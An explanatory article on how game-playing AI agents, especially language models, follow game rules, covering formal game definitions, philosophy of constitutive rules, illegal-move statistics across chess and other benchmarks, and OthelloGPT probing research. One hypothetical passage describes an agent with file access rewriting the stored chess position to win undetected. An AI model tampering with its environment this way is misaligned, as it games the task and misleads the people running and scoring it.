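# Rule-following and norm compliance by game-playing AI agents

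## Rules, norms and legal moves

Game-playing AI agents are computer programs that choose moves in games such as chess, Go or poker. For most of the field's history, programmers built the rules into these programs, so they could make only legal moves. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not move a bishop like a knight. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were not designed for any one game. They play by writing out their moves, which may be illegal. Some newer agents can also run commands on the computer that hosts the game, which gives them ways to win without outplaying their opponent.

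Rule-following matters in practice to anyone who runs a competition between models. *AutoHarness* (2026), in which language models write the software that filters their own moves, reports that illegal moves accounted for 78% of the losses of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in a 2025 chess event. Games also appeal as a way to test whether a machine can work out what is required, forbidden or permitted, because their rules are exact and breaches are easy to establish. Whether they are a good test is harder to say, and depends on distinctions that the everyday phrase "breaking the rules" does not make.

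### What a game is, formally

Computer scientists define a game by its states and what can happen in each. A state *s* is a complete description of a position, including whose turn it is. The legal-move function *L* gives the set *L(s)* of moves available in state *s* to the player whose turn it is. When that player makes a move *m* in *L(s)*, the transition function *T* gives the next state, *s′ = T(s, m)*. The game ends when it reaches a terminal state, where an outcome function gives every player a payoff, for instance 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Card and dice games have the same basic structure, with additions for chance and for what each player can see.

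Take this position in tic-tac-toe, with X to move and numbers marking the free squares:

```
 X | O | O
---+---+---
 4 | X | 6
---+---+---
 7 | 8 | 9
```

Here *L(s)* = {4, 6, 7, 8, 9}. If X takes square 9, the transition function gives a board with a complete diagonal, which is a terminal state with payoffs of 1 for X and −1 for O. If X takes square 4, the game continues with O to move and {6, 7, 8, 9} as the new legal moves. Taking square 4 is legal even though it passes up an immediate win, while taking square 2 is illegal because 2 is not in *L(s)*.

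Researchers have built languages for describing games so that one program can play many games from written descriptions. The Game Description Language uses logical statements to specify the initial state, the legal moves, the next state, the terminal states and the goals (*Inducing game rules from varying quality game play*, 2020). *Repairing General Game Descriptions* (2025) formally defines a move as legal when the rules and the facts of the current position logically imply that it is. Legality cannot depend on what the players are doing at that moment, so the set of legal moves is fixed before anyone acts. Ludii, another system for describing games, computes a new list of legal moves at each state, according to *General Board Game Concepts* (2021). The rules also determine what happens when the list is empty. Ludii makes the player pass, while a chess game ends in checkmate or stalemate.

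A complete description of a chess position must include more than the placement of the pieces, because some legal moves depend on earlier ones. For example, a player may castle (move king and rook together) only if neither piece has moved before. Chess software therefore uses Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN), a single line of text that records the placement of the pieces, the side to move, the remaining castling rights and a few other facts.

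### How programs and language models arrive at a move

A conventional chess program generates the legal moves, *L(s)*, looks ahead at the positions they lead to, and picks the move it rates highest. Inaccurate ratings can make it play badly, but only a bug in the move generator can make it play an illegal move. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin et al., 2025) tested over 50 language models against an opponent that picks legal moves at random. This opponent has no chess strategy but cannot break a rule, whereas many of the models never finished a game because they failed to give a valid move or command.

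A language model writes its reply piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text before it, and can write an illegal move as easily as a legal one. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a paper on models that learn chess from game records, attributes this problem to training, because such models have to infer legality from statistical patterns in the records, and those patterns can fail in unfamiliar positions. General-purpose models have also learned from rulebooks and chess literature, but they also have no component that computes *L(s)*.

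Connecting such a model to a game takes two pieces of software. The rule engine holds the state, checks each move against *L(s)* and applies it. The harness sits between the engine and the model, where it presents the position, reads the reply and handles errors. Game Arena, a platform on which language models play one another, uses a bare version of this arrangement. It is run by Google's data-science site Kaggle. The paper *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) prints one of the platform's chess prompts in full. Black has a king on f3, a rook on f5 and a pawn on b5 (the letter gives the column, the number the row). White has only a king, on h3, and it is Black's turn. The prompt contains the position in FEN, the moves so far, the model's colour and an instruction to give its strongest move, which must be legal. The model reasons in writing and ends with a line that names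 its move, such as "Rh5" for rook to h5.

The harness looks for that line and accepts small notation errors, such as a missing check sign. If the move is in *L(s)*, the engine applies it and stores the new state, and the opponent then receives a prompt. Otherwise, the harness sends the model one more line of text to say that the move was illegal and request another. It never gives the model the reason or a list of legal moves. The model loses the game after a fourth failure on the same turn.

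Other harnesses make different choices, which determine the consequences of an illegal move. In Game Arena's poker, a second illegal action in a row becomes a check (staying in without betting) where possible, and otherwise a fold. Kolasani and colleagues let the model ask for the legal moves before it answers. Providing the list almost eliminates illegal moves, as *ChessArena* (2025) found, since the model then selects from *L(s)* much as a conventional program does. But the same paper found that models given the list often stopped analysing the position and just picked a move.

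### Rules that make the game

The rules behind *L(s)* are of a kind that philosophers call constitutive. John Searle made the distinction between constitutive and regulative rules famous, and restated it in an essay for *The Background of Constitutive Rules*, a 2018 issue of the journal Argumenta. A regulative rule governs something that people could do anyway. Drivers in the United States must keep to the right, but people would still drive without that rule. A constitutive rule helps to create the activity it governs. Without the rule that a king moves one square at a time, and the other rules of chess, there would be no chess kings to restrict, only pieces of wood. Searle gives such rules the form "x counts as y in context c". For example, moving one square counts as a legal move for the king in chess.

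Searle thought that anyone who does not follow at least a large part of the rules of chess is not playing chess. In *Constitutive Rules*, Indrek Reiland (2020) objects that obeying the rules is neither sufficient nor necessary for playing. A person who copies the moves of a distant match onto a display board obeys every rule without playing, and a basketball player who fouls on purpose because the state of the game calls for it breaks a rule but is still playing. Reiland holds that playing depends instead on the rules being in force for the player.

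Bernard Suits (1973) set out in *The Elements of Sport* to explain why anyone would accept rules that make a goal harder to reach. A runner who cut across the infield to reach the finishing line first would not have won the race, and a boxer who put the opponent on the floor with a pistol would not have won the fight. On Suits's analysis, a game has a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as crossing a line first. Its rules prohibit the most efficient means to that goal, and the players accept those rules just so that the activity can take place. Suits summarizes playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

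A chess program probably does not accept rules in this sense, and a language model that has merely received a prompt is not obviously better placed. Reiland's *Squid Games and the Lusory Attitude* offers a way around this problem. It argues that the characters in the television series *Squid Game*, who must play children's games or be killed, are still playing even though they do not accept the rules for the sake of the game. It is enough that somebody has put the rules in force to make the game possible. If that is right, the organisers of a chess event can put the rules in force for a model, and a breach is a real breach whatever the model's attitude, if it has one. Suits's distinction between reaching the goal and winning still holds on this account. It is probably the part of his theory that matters most for AI agents, since a program that gets the software to report a win has not necessarily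 won.

An action is obligatory if the agent must do it, prohibited if the agent must not do it, and permitted if the agent may do it. Prohibiting an act means obliging the agent to refrain from it, and in the simplest systems whatever is not prohibited is permitted. Deontic logic, the formal logic of these notions, also deals with more complex systems. Every move in *L(s)* is permitted and every other move is prohibited. Chess does not allow passing, so the player is obliged to choose a move from *L(s)*. If only one move gets the king out of check, that move is obligatory.

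### What a rule engine can prevent

A norm here means a standard that an agent can break, and software changes what an agent can do. On a physical board, players can break any rule of chess. Reiland recounts that at the 2017 World Blitz Championship, Magnus Carlsen gave check with a rook and Ernesto Inarkiev replied with an illegal knight check. Carlsen, short of time, moved his king by instinct. The final ruling was that play should resume from the last legal position.

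A rule engine prevents that sequence because it checks each move before changing the position. If a player tries to advance a pawn two squares for a second time, the position doesn't change. A language model can still write the illegal move, which breaks the prompt's instruction to play a legal one. The rule that determines what can happen on the board is therefore also a norm for the model.

Some rules of chess govern how a player acts rather than which moves are legal in a position. A player must not castle with two hands, for example, or move with one hand and press the clock with the other. As Reiland points out, the game still advances when a player breaks such a rule, but the player takes a penalty. Secretly getting help from a stronger program breaks a similar rule in online chess. When the engine receives "Rh5", it checks only whether that move is in *L(s)*, which does not depend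 on who thought of the move or what else the agent did on the machine in the meantime.

### Three kinds of failure

The endgame in Game Arena's prompt shows the difference between an illegal move and a format error, which people tend to lump together. Black has fifteen legal moves in this position. If the model playing Black answers "Kg3" (king to g3), the harness can read the move, but the engine rejects it as illegal because a king may not move next to the enemy king. If the model instead writes "I close in with my king", it makes a format error because the harness cannot read a move from the answer. Game Arena responds to both errors with the same request to try again.

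Now suppose the agent playing White, one move from checkmate, can also write to the file where the program stores the position. It deletes the black rook and gives White a queen. Every move the engine checks from then on is legal, and White wins. Like Suits's runner who cuts across the infield, the agent has reached the goal by breaking the rules, and here nothing detects it. This is an exploit, a way to win or score that the software permits but the game's designers or organisers did not intend.

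A model can break an added norm with a legal move and no tampering. Suppose a teacher sets up the same endgame so that a pupil can practise defending as White, and tells the model playing Black not to give mate before move 60. At move 54, according to the FEN line, the model plays Rh5. This is checkmate because the rook covers the column where the white king stands and the black king guards the squares beside it. The move is legal and wins the game under the ordinary rules of chess, but the model has disobeyed the teacher's instruction.

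A failure can move from one of these categories to another because the people who run a game can change *L*. Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, give the example of American football players who once linked arms in a V-shaped wedge in front of the ball carrier and charged. No rule prohibited the wedge, which was effective but dangerous and dull. It was later banned to protect values such as skill and flair, which the rulebook doesn't mention. Following Wittgenstein, Badea and Artus argue that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application, so an inventive agent may always find a reading that the people who wrote it would reject. This seems too strong for chess moves, since *L(s)* leaves an agent nothing to interpret. It applies much better to the setting around the game, where an agent with access to files and tools has to interpret an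 instruction such as "win".

Game Arena's designers met a mild case of a legal but unwelcome strategy in Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to identify the werewolves hidden among them. Under the standard rules, the Seer, who can learn other players' roles, could come forward at once, and the Doctor could then protect the Seer every night. In 500 trial games with one model in all eight seats, the villagers won 73.4% of the time. The designers made the Seer and Doctor's strategy illegal by barring the Doctor from protecting the same player two nights running. They also changed the rules on self-protection, tied votes and the order of play, and the villagers' win rate fell to 56.7%. The chess teacher could likewise have the engine leave Rh5 out of *L(s)* until move 60. The model could still write the move, but the pupil's game would go on.

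## How illegal moves are counted

A harness can record the illegal moves that the rule engine rejects. Researchers use these records to compare how well models follow a game's rules. The published figures are harder to compare than they look, because harnesses give models different numbers of chances to make a legal move and researchers divide the errors by different totals.

### From reply to forfeit

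Like Game Arena, most harnesses record each format error or illegal move and let the model try again, up to a fixed limit. A model that reaches the limit forfeits the game, whatever the position on the board.

Suppose the model playing Black in the rook endgame described earlier first writes "I close in with my king", then "Kg3", and finally "Rh5". The harness records a format error, an illegal move and a legal move in one turn. The model's illegal-move rate per turn is 100%, because it made one illegal move in one turn. Its rate per attempt is 33%, or 67% if format errors count as well. Counting only forfeits would show no problem, since Rh5 is checkmate and Black has won.

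Harnesses differ in how many attempts at a legal move they allow before a model forfeits. Kolasani and colleagues allow three. *ChessArena*, a platform on which language models play chess against one another, allows five retries after the first attempt. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a set of planning and game tests, ends a game only after ten illegal moves in a row on the same turn. Some harnesses never impose a forfeit. *LUDOBENCH* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) tests models on Ludo, a board game in which players race pieces by rolling a die. When a model gives an invalid answer, the software records the error and plays a random legal move instead.

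### Three different rates

The illegal-move rate per turn is the number of illegal moves divided by the number of turns the model took. It can exceed 100% because a model allowed several attempts per turn can make several illegal moves in one turn. The share of games with a violation is the number of games with at least one illegal move divided by the total number of games. The share of games lost through violations includes only games that ended because the model ran out of attempts.

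Illegal moves accounted for 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in the 2025 chess event mentioned at the start. This is a share of losses, so it does not measure how often the model made illegal moves. A model that lost nine games, seven of them through illegal moves, would have the same 78% whether it had played ten games or a thousand.

A simple calculation shows how the three rates are related. Let *p* be the probability that an attempt is illegal, and assume for now that it is the same on every turn. The probability that a model gets through *n* turns without an illegal first attempt is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one violation in the game is

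1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p*, the chance of an illegal move on each turn, is 1% and turns are independent, a model will make at least one illegal move in 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%, of its 40-turn games. If *p* is 10%, the figure is 98.5%, so the model would rarely finish a game if the first illegal move lost it.

Retries change the picture. If a model has *k* attempts per turn, it forfeits only when all *k* are illegal. If the attempts are independent, meaning that a failure on one makes failure on the next neither more nor less likely, this happens with probability *p*ᵏ on each turn. The probability of a forfeit at some point in the game is then

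1 − (1 − *p*ᵏ)ⁿ.

If a model has a 10% chance of making an illegal move on each attempt (*p*) and gets three attempts per turn (*k*), the chance that all three are illegal is *p*ᵏ, or 0.1%. Over 40 turns, the model would break a rule in 98.5% of its games but forfeit only 3.9% of them.

### Why retries may not help that much

Attempts are probably not independent. A model that misreads the position, for example by treating the enemy king as one square further away than it is, gets the same position on its second attempt and may well misread it the same way. Researchers also tend to run these tests at a low temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Kolasani and colleagues use 0.3 by default and *ChessArena* uses 0.2, where 0 means almost no randomness. At such settings, a second reply will often resemble the first. In the extreme case, a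 model that always repeats its illegal move would gain nothing from retries and would forfeit 98.5% of its games instead of 3.9%.

Retries could also work better than independent attempts, because the request to try again gives the model new information. In Kolasani and colleagues' harness, the request quotes the rejected move and gives the position in FEN, so a model that had lost track of a piece might notice its mistake.

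The results in *SPIN-Bench* suggest that repeated illegal moves are a problem, at least for older models. In chess, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo made 0.371 illegal moves per turn and lost 85.7% of its games by making ten illegal attempts in a row. (The paper labels these columns as percentages, but the values make sense only as fractions.) If each attempt had an independent 37.1% chance of being illegal, ten in a row would happen on only about one turn in 20,000. Ten illegal moves in each of those games come to an average of about 8.6 per game across all games. If a typical game lasted around 23 turns, the losing turns would account for every illegal move the model made. It may have played legally for long stretches and then reached one position in which it could not find a legal move.

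A model's illegal-move rate is a poor guide to how often it forfeits. In chess, Qwen2.5 72B made more illegal moves per turn than GPT-4o mini (0.265 against 0.172) but forfeited only 6.9% of its games because of them, while GPT-4o mini forfeited 38.9%. Yao and colleagues interpret a high illegal-move rate with few forfeits as a sign that a model is good at correcting itself.

The assumption that *p* stays the same throughout a game is also doubtful. Across all the models in *ChessArena*, 5.4% of attempts in the first 40 moves were illegal, compared with 1.9% between moves 80 and 120. *ChessArena* attributes the fall to simpler positions late in the game, when fewer pieces remain. That is plausible, but models that make the most illegal moves also tend to forfeit early, so the late positions come disproportionately from the more reliable models.

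### Games that end in instruction errors

*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani and colleagues, December 2025) shows that forfeits can dominate results. Each model played 30 games as Black against the opponent that picks legal moves at random. Every chess turn began a new conversation, in which the model could ask for the board, ask for the list of legal moves, or make a move. The model lost if it failed three times to give a valid command or move, or if it used ten conversation turns without moving. Kolasani and colleagues call both kinds of loss instruction-following errors.

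On average, these errors ended 71.9% of games for ordinary models and 24.4% for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The paper presents these averages as covering the 44 models that scored above zero against the random opponent, but its per-model results for those 44 average only about 41% and 9%. The published figures match if they also include 35 other models that lost every game through instruction errors. Reasoning models do better either way, but the lower figures are the better measure of how often a reasonably capable model failed.

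Reasoning models also differ widely from one another, which the averages don't show. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, made no instruction errors in its 30 games and, with medium reasoning effort, won them all. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, lost 60% of its games because of such errors.

A model can fail to follow instructions without making an illegal move. Per 1,000 moves, the models made about 75 illegal moves and gave about 123 replies in which the software could not find a valid command. Some losses involved neither. Claude 3 Haiku lost 90% of its games by reaching the limit of ten conversation turns, which typically happens when a model keeps asking for the board and the legal moves without choosing one. A count of illegal moves would miss these losses.

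A further experiment suggests that many of the failures had little to do with chess. Kolasani and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family propose replies, which a second GPT-4.1 model combined into a final answer. DeepSeek-R1 alone had played only 62% of its games to a natural end and scored 32%, counting a draw as half a win. The combined system completed all of its games and scored 63%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 42% to 79% with the same kind of help. The GPT-4.1 models were weak chess players, so the systems probably improved mostly because they gave answers that the software could use.

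A model can follow the rules without making much progress towards winning. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o made no instruction errors in its 30 games, but it won only one. It drew 90% of the games, mostly by reaching the limit of 100 moves per side.

Researchers also have to decide how to count games in which a model does not answer in time. Kolasani and colleagues excluded these games from the tests against the random opponent, because they wanted to study the models' behaviour, but counted them as losses in a second set of tests against a chess engine. With high reasoning effort, OpenAI's o4-mini timed out in 6 of 33 games at the engine's lowest level, and those losses do not measure whether the model knows the rules.

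These scores describe models from 2025 and earlier, none of which is current in late 2026. The best of them had already stopped losing games this way in Kolasani and colleagues' harness, so the averages are not reliable estimates for today's leading systems.

### Format errors, illegal moves and the list of legal moves

*ChessArena* (September 2025) reports the two kinds of failure separately, each as a share of all attempts. It also gives results for several models both with and without a list of legal moves in the prompt. The table shows four of these models, all of which received the position in FEN and could reason before answering.

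| Model | List of legal moves | Format errors | Illegal moves | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | No | 51.1% | 1.6% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 31.8% | 0.5% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 38.5% | 9.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 5.0% | 1.6% | 93.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 9.8% | 18.4% | 71.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 1.4% | 40.8% | 57.8% |

A single failure rate would be misleading because it combines illegal moves with format errors. Without the list of legal moves, o3 failed on 53% of its attempts and DeepSeek-V3 on 42%, but almost all of o3's failures were format errors. When the software could read a move in the reply, that move was illegal only about 3% of the time for o3, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3. Providing the list reduced DeepSeek-V3's illegal moves from 40.8% to 0.5%. It had much less effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro's format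 errors, as one would expect, because knowing which moves are legal does not help a model format its answer correctly.

The o3 result also shows why results from different harnesses should be compared with caution. The model had no instruction errors in *LLM CHESS* but forfeited 6 of its 28 games in *ChessArena*. *LLM CHESS* lets a model ask for the legal moves and accepts a short command, while *ChessArena* required the move inside a marked answer block and gave o3 no list of legal moves. Yet in a separate *ChessArena* test on 1,000 single positions, o3 gave a legal move 98.0% of the time without a list. It is not clear why it presented its answers so much less reliably in full games.

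The forfeits provide another check on whether retries are independent. GPT-4.1 failed on 28.2% of its attempts without the list. If these failures were independent, six in a row would be so rare that the model would forfeit fewer than one game in 100. It forfeited 34 of 106. o3 forfeited about a fifth of its games, while independence would predict between a fifth and a third, depending on how one counts the moves in a game. The two models may differ because a reminder is enough to correct a badly presented answer but does little for a model that has misread the board. Gemini 2.5 Pro made errors of both kinds and falls in between. It forfeited 11 of 28 games, while independence would predict at most about six.

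The single-position test shows the list's effect more clearly, since each model had only one attempt at each position. When the researchers removed the list, GPT-4.1's share of legal moves fell from 97.5% to 71.6%, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 100% to 82.5%. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, it fell from 96.2% to 9.8%. A high score with the list is therefore weak evidence that a model can work out legality for itself. After further training on chess, Qwen3-8B reached 87.6% without the list, so a low score does not show that a model of that size cannot learn the rules well enough to play.

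*ChessArena* also makes the task harder with "blindfold" games, in which the model receives the moves played so far but no description of the current position (the FEN), and has to reconstruct the board. Without a list of legal moves, DeepSeek-R1 gave legal moves in only 44.6% of the blindfold positions, about half its share with the FEN. The rules were the same in both tests, so the additional illegal moves must come from difficulty in keeping track of the pieces. An illegal move can result from not knowing a rule or from applying a known rule to the wrong position, and the two causes cannot be distinguished from the count alone.

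A model could keep its illegal-move rate low by choosing only simple moves, such as pushing a pawn one square, without knowing how the other pieces move. *ChessArena* therefore includes a test in which the model has to identify the piece on a given square and list all its legal moves. The test measures precision (the share of the listed moves that are legal) and recall (the share of the legal moves that the model listed). In some questions, the square was empty or held an opponent's piece, so the correct answer was an empty list. Across 200 questions, o3 scored 98.5% on both measures, while GPT-4.1 scored 89.3% on precision and 92.1% on recall. Qwen3-8B, before its chess training, scored 14.1% and 18.8%. This is closer to a test of whether a model knows *L(s)*, although it still shows only what the model writes, not what it represents internally.

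### Simple and complex games

In March 2025, Yao and colleagues tested whether models make more illegal moves in games with more complicated rules. The models played tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and chess, and were given the list of legal moves in all three. In Connect Four, players try to get four discs in a row, and each move is just a choice of which column to drop a disc into. The table shows illegal moves per turn for six of the 14 models, and the share of chess games each lost through illegal moves.

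| Model | Tic-tac-toe | Connect Four | Chess | Chess games lost this way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.081 | 0.039 | 0.371 | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.128 | 0.110 | 0.172 | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.049 | 0.018 | 0.265 | 6.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.223 | 0.114 | 0.017 | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.406 | 0.264 | 0.045 | 0% |
| o1-preview | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that illegal moves become more common as games become more complex. That is clearly true of forfeits, meaning games lost through illegal moves. No model forfeited a game of tic-tac-toe, only Mistral's 7B model forfeited any games of Connect Four, and eight of the 14 models forfeited games of chess.

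The rates per turn support the conclusion much less well. Half of the models made more illegal moves per turn in tic-tac-toe than in chess, and the averages for the two games are almost the same, at 0.14 and 0.15. Every model had a lower rate in Connect Four than in tic-tac-toe, although tic-tac-toe is the simpler game. Yao and colleagues suggest that this is because a tic-tac-toe move requires a row and a column, while a Connect Four move requires only a column. If so, the format of a move can matter as much as the rules. Game length probably explains part of the difference in forfeits, because a longer game gives a player more opportunities to get stuck. A player takes at most five turns in tic-tac-toe and 21 in Connect Four, but can easily take 40 or more in chess.

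In *LUDOBENCH* (April 2026), Jain and Kumar gave each model the rules, the positions of the pieces and the die roll, and asked which piece to move, without listing the legal moves. They tested each model once on each of 480 constructed positions. The models were already old when the paper was published. Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek's chat model made illegal choices in under 1% of cases, Qwen-Plus in 4%, Llama 4 Scout in 8%, Gemma 3 12B in 10% and Qwen2.5-7B in about 40%.

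These averages depend heavily on which positions the researchers chose. Qwen-Plus made no illegal choices in most types of position, but it failed 43% of the time when the die would take a piece past the finishing square, which Ludo does not allow. It had apparently not mastered that rule, which the 4% average does not show. Qwen2.5-7B, the least reliable model overall, made no errors in three types of position where the die showed a six, but it failed more than half the time in most of the other types. A six lets a player either bring out a new piece or advance one already on the track, so nearly any answer is legal.

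Illegal-move rates depend partly on how likely a blind guess is to be legal. A Ludo player has only four pieces, so a guess will often be legal. A chess player who isn't given a list of legal moves can write thousands of combinations of starting and finishing squares, of which perhaps 30 are legal in a typical position. A 10% illegal-move rate is therefore a weaker performance in Ludo than in chess without a list.

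Jain and Kumar recorded the errors before their software substituted a random legal move, and they judged strategy only on the valid answers. This keeps rule-following separate from skill, which is useful because the two most reliable models often made opposite choices. When a player could either capture an opponent's piece or bring one of its own home, DeepSeek's model always captured, while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually brought its own piece home. Each of the six models agreed with a look-ahead search program in only 40% to 46% of positions, whatever its illegal-move rate.

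### When other players' errors decide the result

In a game with several players, one player's error affects everyone else. *MINDGAMES* (2026), by the organisers and participants of a contest at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, analyses the errors of agents that 76 teams submitted to play four games. It reports the share of games in which at least one player made an error.

In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide a fixed number of troops among several battlefields, and the player with more troops on a battlefield wins it. In the final stage, 8.5% of 1,491 games contained an error. The organisers recorded 114 inputs with an invalid format and only 11 allocations that broke the game's rules, for example by using more troops than the player had.

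The proportions were different in Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to help a teammate find certain words on the board. Errors occurred in 38.6% of 879 games, and every one was an illegal clue that gave away a hidden word. The software could read these clues, but the rules prohibited them. In Secret Mafia, a six-player relative of Werewolf, 50.3% of 882 games contained an error. Most were invalid moves, but in 45 cases an agent tried to protect a player who had already left the game.

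The 50.3% for Secret Mafia is not directly comparable with the other two figures. In Colonel Blotto and Codenames, every recorded error ended the game, but the Secret Mafia figure also includes errors that the software corrected before play continued. It is therefore the share of games with a violation, not the share lost because of one.

Games with more players also have more chances to contain an error, and Colonel Blotto has two players, Codenames four and Secret Mafia six. If all players were equally likely to err, independently of one another, the published shares would mean that about 4% of players erred per game in Colonel Blotto and about 11% in both Codenames and Secret Mafia. By this rough estimate, an individual agent was no more likely to err in Secret Mafia than in Codenames. But a small group of agents caused an unusually large number of the errors in Secret Mafia, so the average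 does not describe a typical agent there well.

The fourth game was a three-player iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or betray each opponent. The organisers recorded no errors in 1,012 games. The choice is simple, but the harness also replaced invalid actions with a default choice, so an agent could give an unusable answer without adding to the error count. The zero is therefore much weaker evidence of rule-following than it would be if the harness had recorded every failed attempt.

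Between the first and last stages of the contest, error rates fell from 85.4% to 38.6% of games in Codenames and from 77.9% to 50.3% in Secret Mafia. The teams had time to improve their agents, and some of the stronger teams added code that checked an action before submitting it, so the fall reflects better software around the models as well as any improvement in the models.

Forfeits can also distort a ranking, because an agent gains from an opponent's error without doing anything to earn it. *MINDGAMES* warns that the Secret Mafia rankings may reward agents for surviving other players' mistakes as much as for playing well. The same problem appears in *ChessArena*, where 31.1% of games ended in a forfeit and 25.2% in checkmate. A program that picks legal moves at random won 91 of its 284 games there, 87 by forfeit and four by checkmate. Its rating of 1524 was slightly above that of the large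 language model Qwen3-235B-A22B, though the difference was within the margin of error. That model forfeited 18 of its 146 games even though it received the list of legal moves.

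## What a model represents about legality

Counts of illegal moves do not show whether a model misunderstood a rule or lost track of the position. Researchers with access to a network's internals can look for a representation of the position. Most of this work concerns OthelloGPT, a small network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. It was trained on moves alone, without a rulebook or any other text, so whatever it represents about legality comes from those moves.

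### A network trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. The game begins with four discs in the centre, and Black moves first:

```
    C  D  E  F
3   .  .  .  .
4   .  W  B  .
5   .  B  W  .
6   .  .  .  .
```

A move is legal only if it encloses an unbroken line of one or more of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. All the enclosed discs then change colour. Black can start with D3, for example, because the white disc on D4 then lies between black discs on D3 and D5. A player with no legal move misses a turn.

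Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained OthelloGPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network learned to predict the next move from a list of the previous ones, such as "D3, C3, C4", without being given the board, the colours or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising whole games cannot explain this result, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed every training game that began with one particular opening move, about a quarter of all possible games.

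*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares OthelloGPT to a crow outside a window. The crow can hear two people call out their moves but cannot see the board. After many games, it starts calling out moves itself, and nearly all of them are legal. The crow might have picked up superficial patterns in the sequences of moves, or it might be keeping track of the board.

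### Reading the board from the activations

As OthelloGPT processes a list of moves, each of its eight layers produces 512 numbers, called activations, for every move. A linear probe tests whether the state of the board can be worked out from these activations. For each square, it computes three weighted sums of the activations, one for each possible state of the square, and picks the state with the highest sum. Researchers fit the weights on positions where they know the board, then test the probe on other games.

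Li and colleagues used linear probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, not much better than the rate of about 27% for probes on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, reduced the error to 1.7%. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a nonlinear probe may compute the board state on its own instead of finding it in the network.

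Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* by changing the labels. Their linear probes classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, with up to 99.6% accuracy. The change matters because a disc's colour depends on both this label and whose turn it is, and a linear probe's weighted sum cannot combine the two in that way. The new labels also suit the task, since they make the flanking rule the same for both players.

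Even a high probe score has to be compared with a baseline, because some of the board is easy to guess from the moves. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers on who had placed each disc and when, without computing which discs had changed colour, and they were right about 80% of the time. The linear probe for black, white and empty scored 74% in the same tests, so it provides no evidence that the network tracks the flips. The probe for the players' own discs scored 99%, which closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. It therefore recovers most of the effect of the flips, which a record of placements leaves out.

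### From information to use

A probe can show that information is present in a network, but the network may not use it. To test for use, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes as expected. Nanda and colleagues did this by adding a multiple of a probe's weights to the activations, so that one player's disc would read as the other's. They then compared OthelloGPT's most likely moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both missing and extra moves as errors. Over 1,000 tests, the network averaged 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it. Li and colleagues had already achieved a similar result with nonlinear probes, including for boards that no legal game could produce.

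These experiments are strong evidence that OthelloGPT uses its representation of the board to choose moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the standard account, in which the network first updates its representation of the board, something close to the state *s*, and then uses it to compute the legal moves, *L(s)*.

Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the whole board could be read correctly with the earliest layer at which the network's predictions matched the legal moves. From about move 30, the predictions sometimes matched the legal moves before the whole board could be read, and this became more common towards the end of the game. The network may use shortcuts late in the game, because few squares are still empty and many of them are legal moves. But editing the network's board representation at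 that stage still changed the predicted moves, with an average of only 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use the representation alongside any shortcuts.

### Many small rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence that the network combines many rules, each covering a small part of the board. This seems messier than the short procedure a programmer would use to check legality, which follows each line outwards from a square. One of the network's rules applies when a player has played A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty. It pushes the network towards treating the discs on B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct it.

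Lin and colleagues also found individual neurons that respond to the patterns that make a move legal, such as a particular line of the opponent's discs with one of the player's own at the end. Othello has 1,036 of these patterns. Neurons in just three layers, each tied to a single move, identified 75.2% of the patterns almost perfectly. Switching off one of these neurons usually changed the probability of its move by only a percent or two, as expected if many neurons contribute to each prediction. Other neurons respond mainly to how far the game has gone, which is useful because some moves, such as corners, cannot be legal in the first few turns.

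It is debatable whether this means OthelloGPT has failed to learn the rule. One commenter on the post pointed out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves also performs a long series of local checks. If the checks all happened at the same time, as they do within a layer of a network, the procedure behind them would be hard to see. Another commenter noted that updating the board one move at a time could take 60 steps, while OthelloGPT has only eight layers. A collection of local rules may be close to the best such a network can do.

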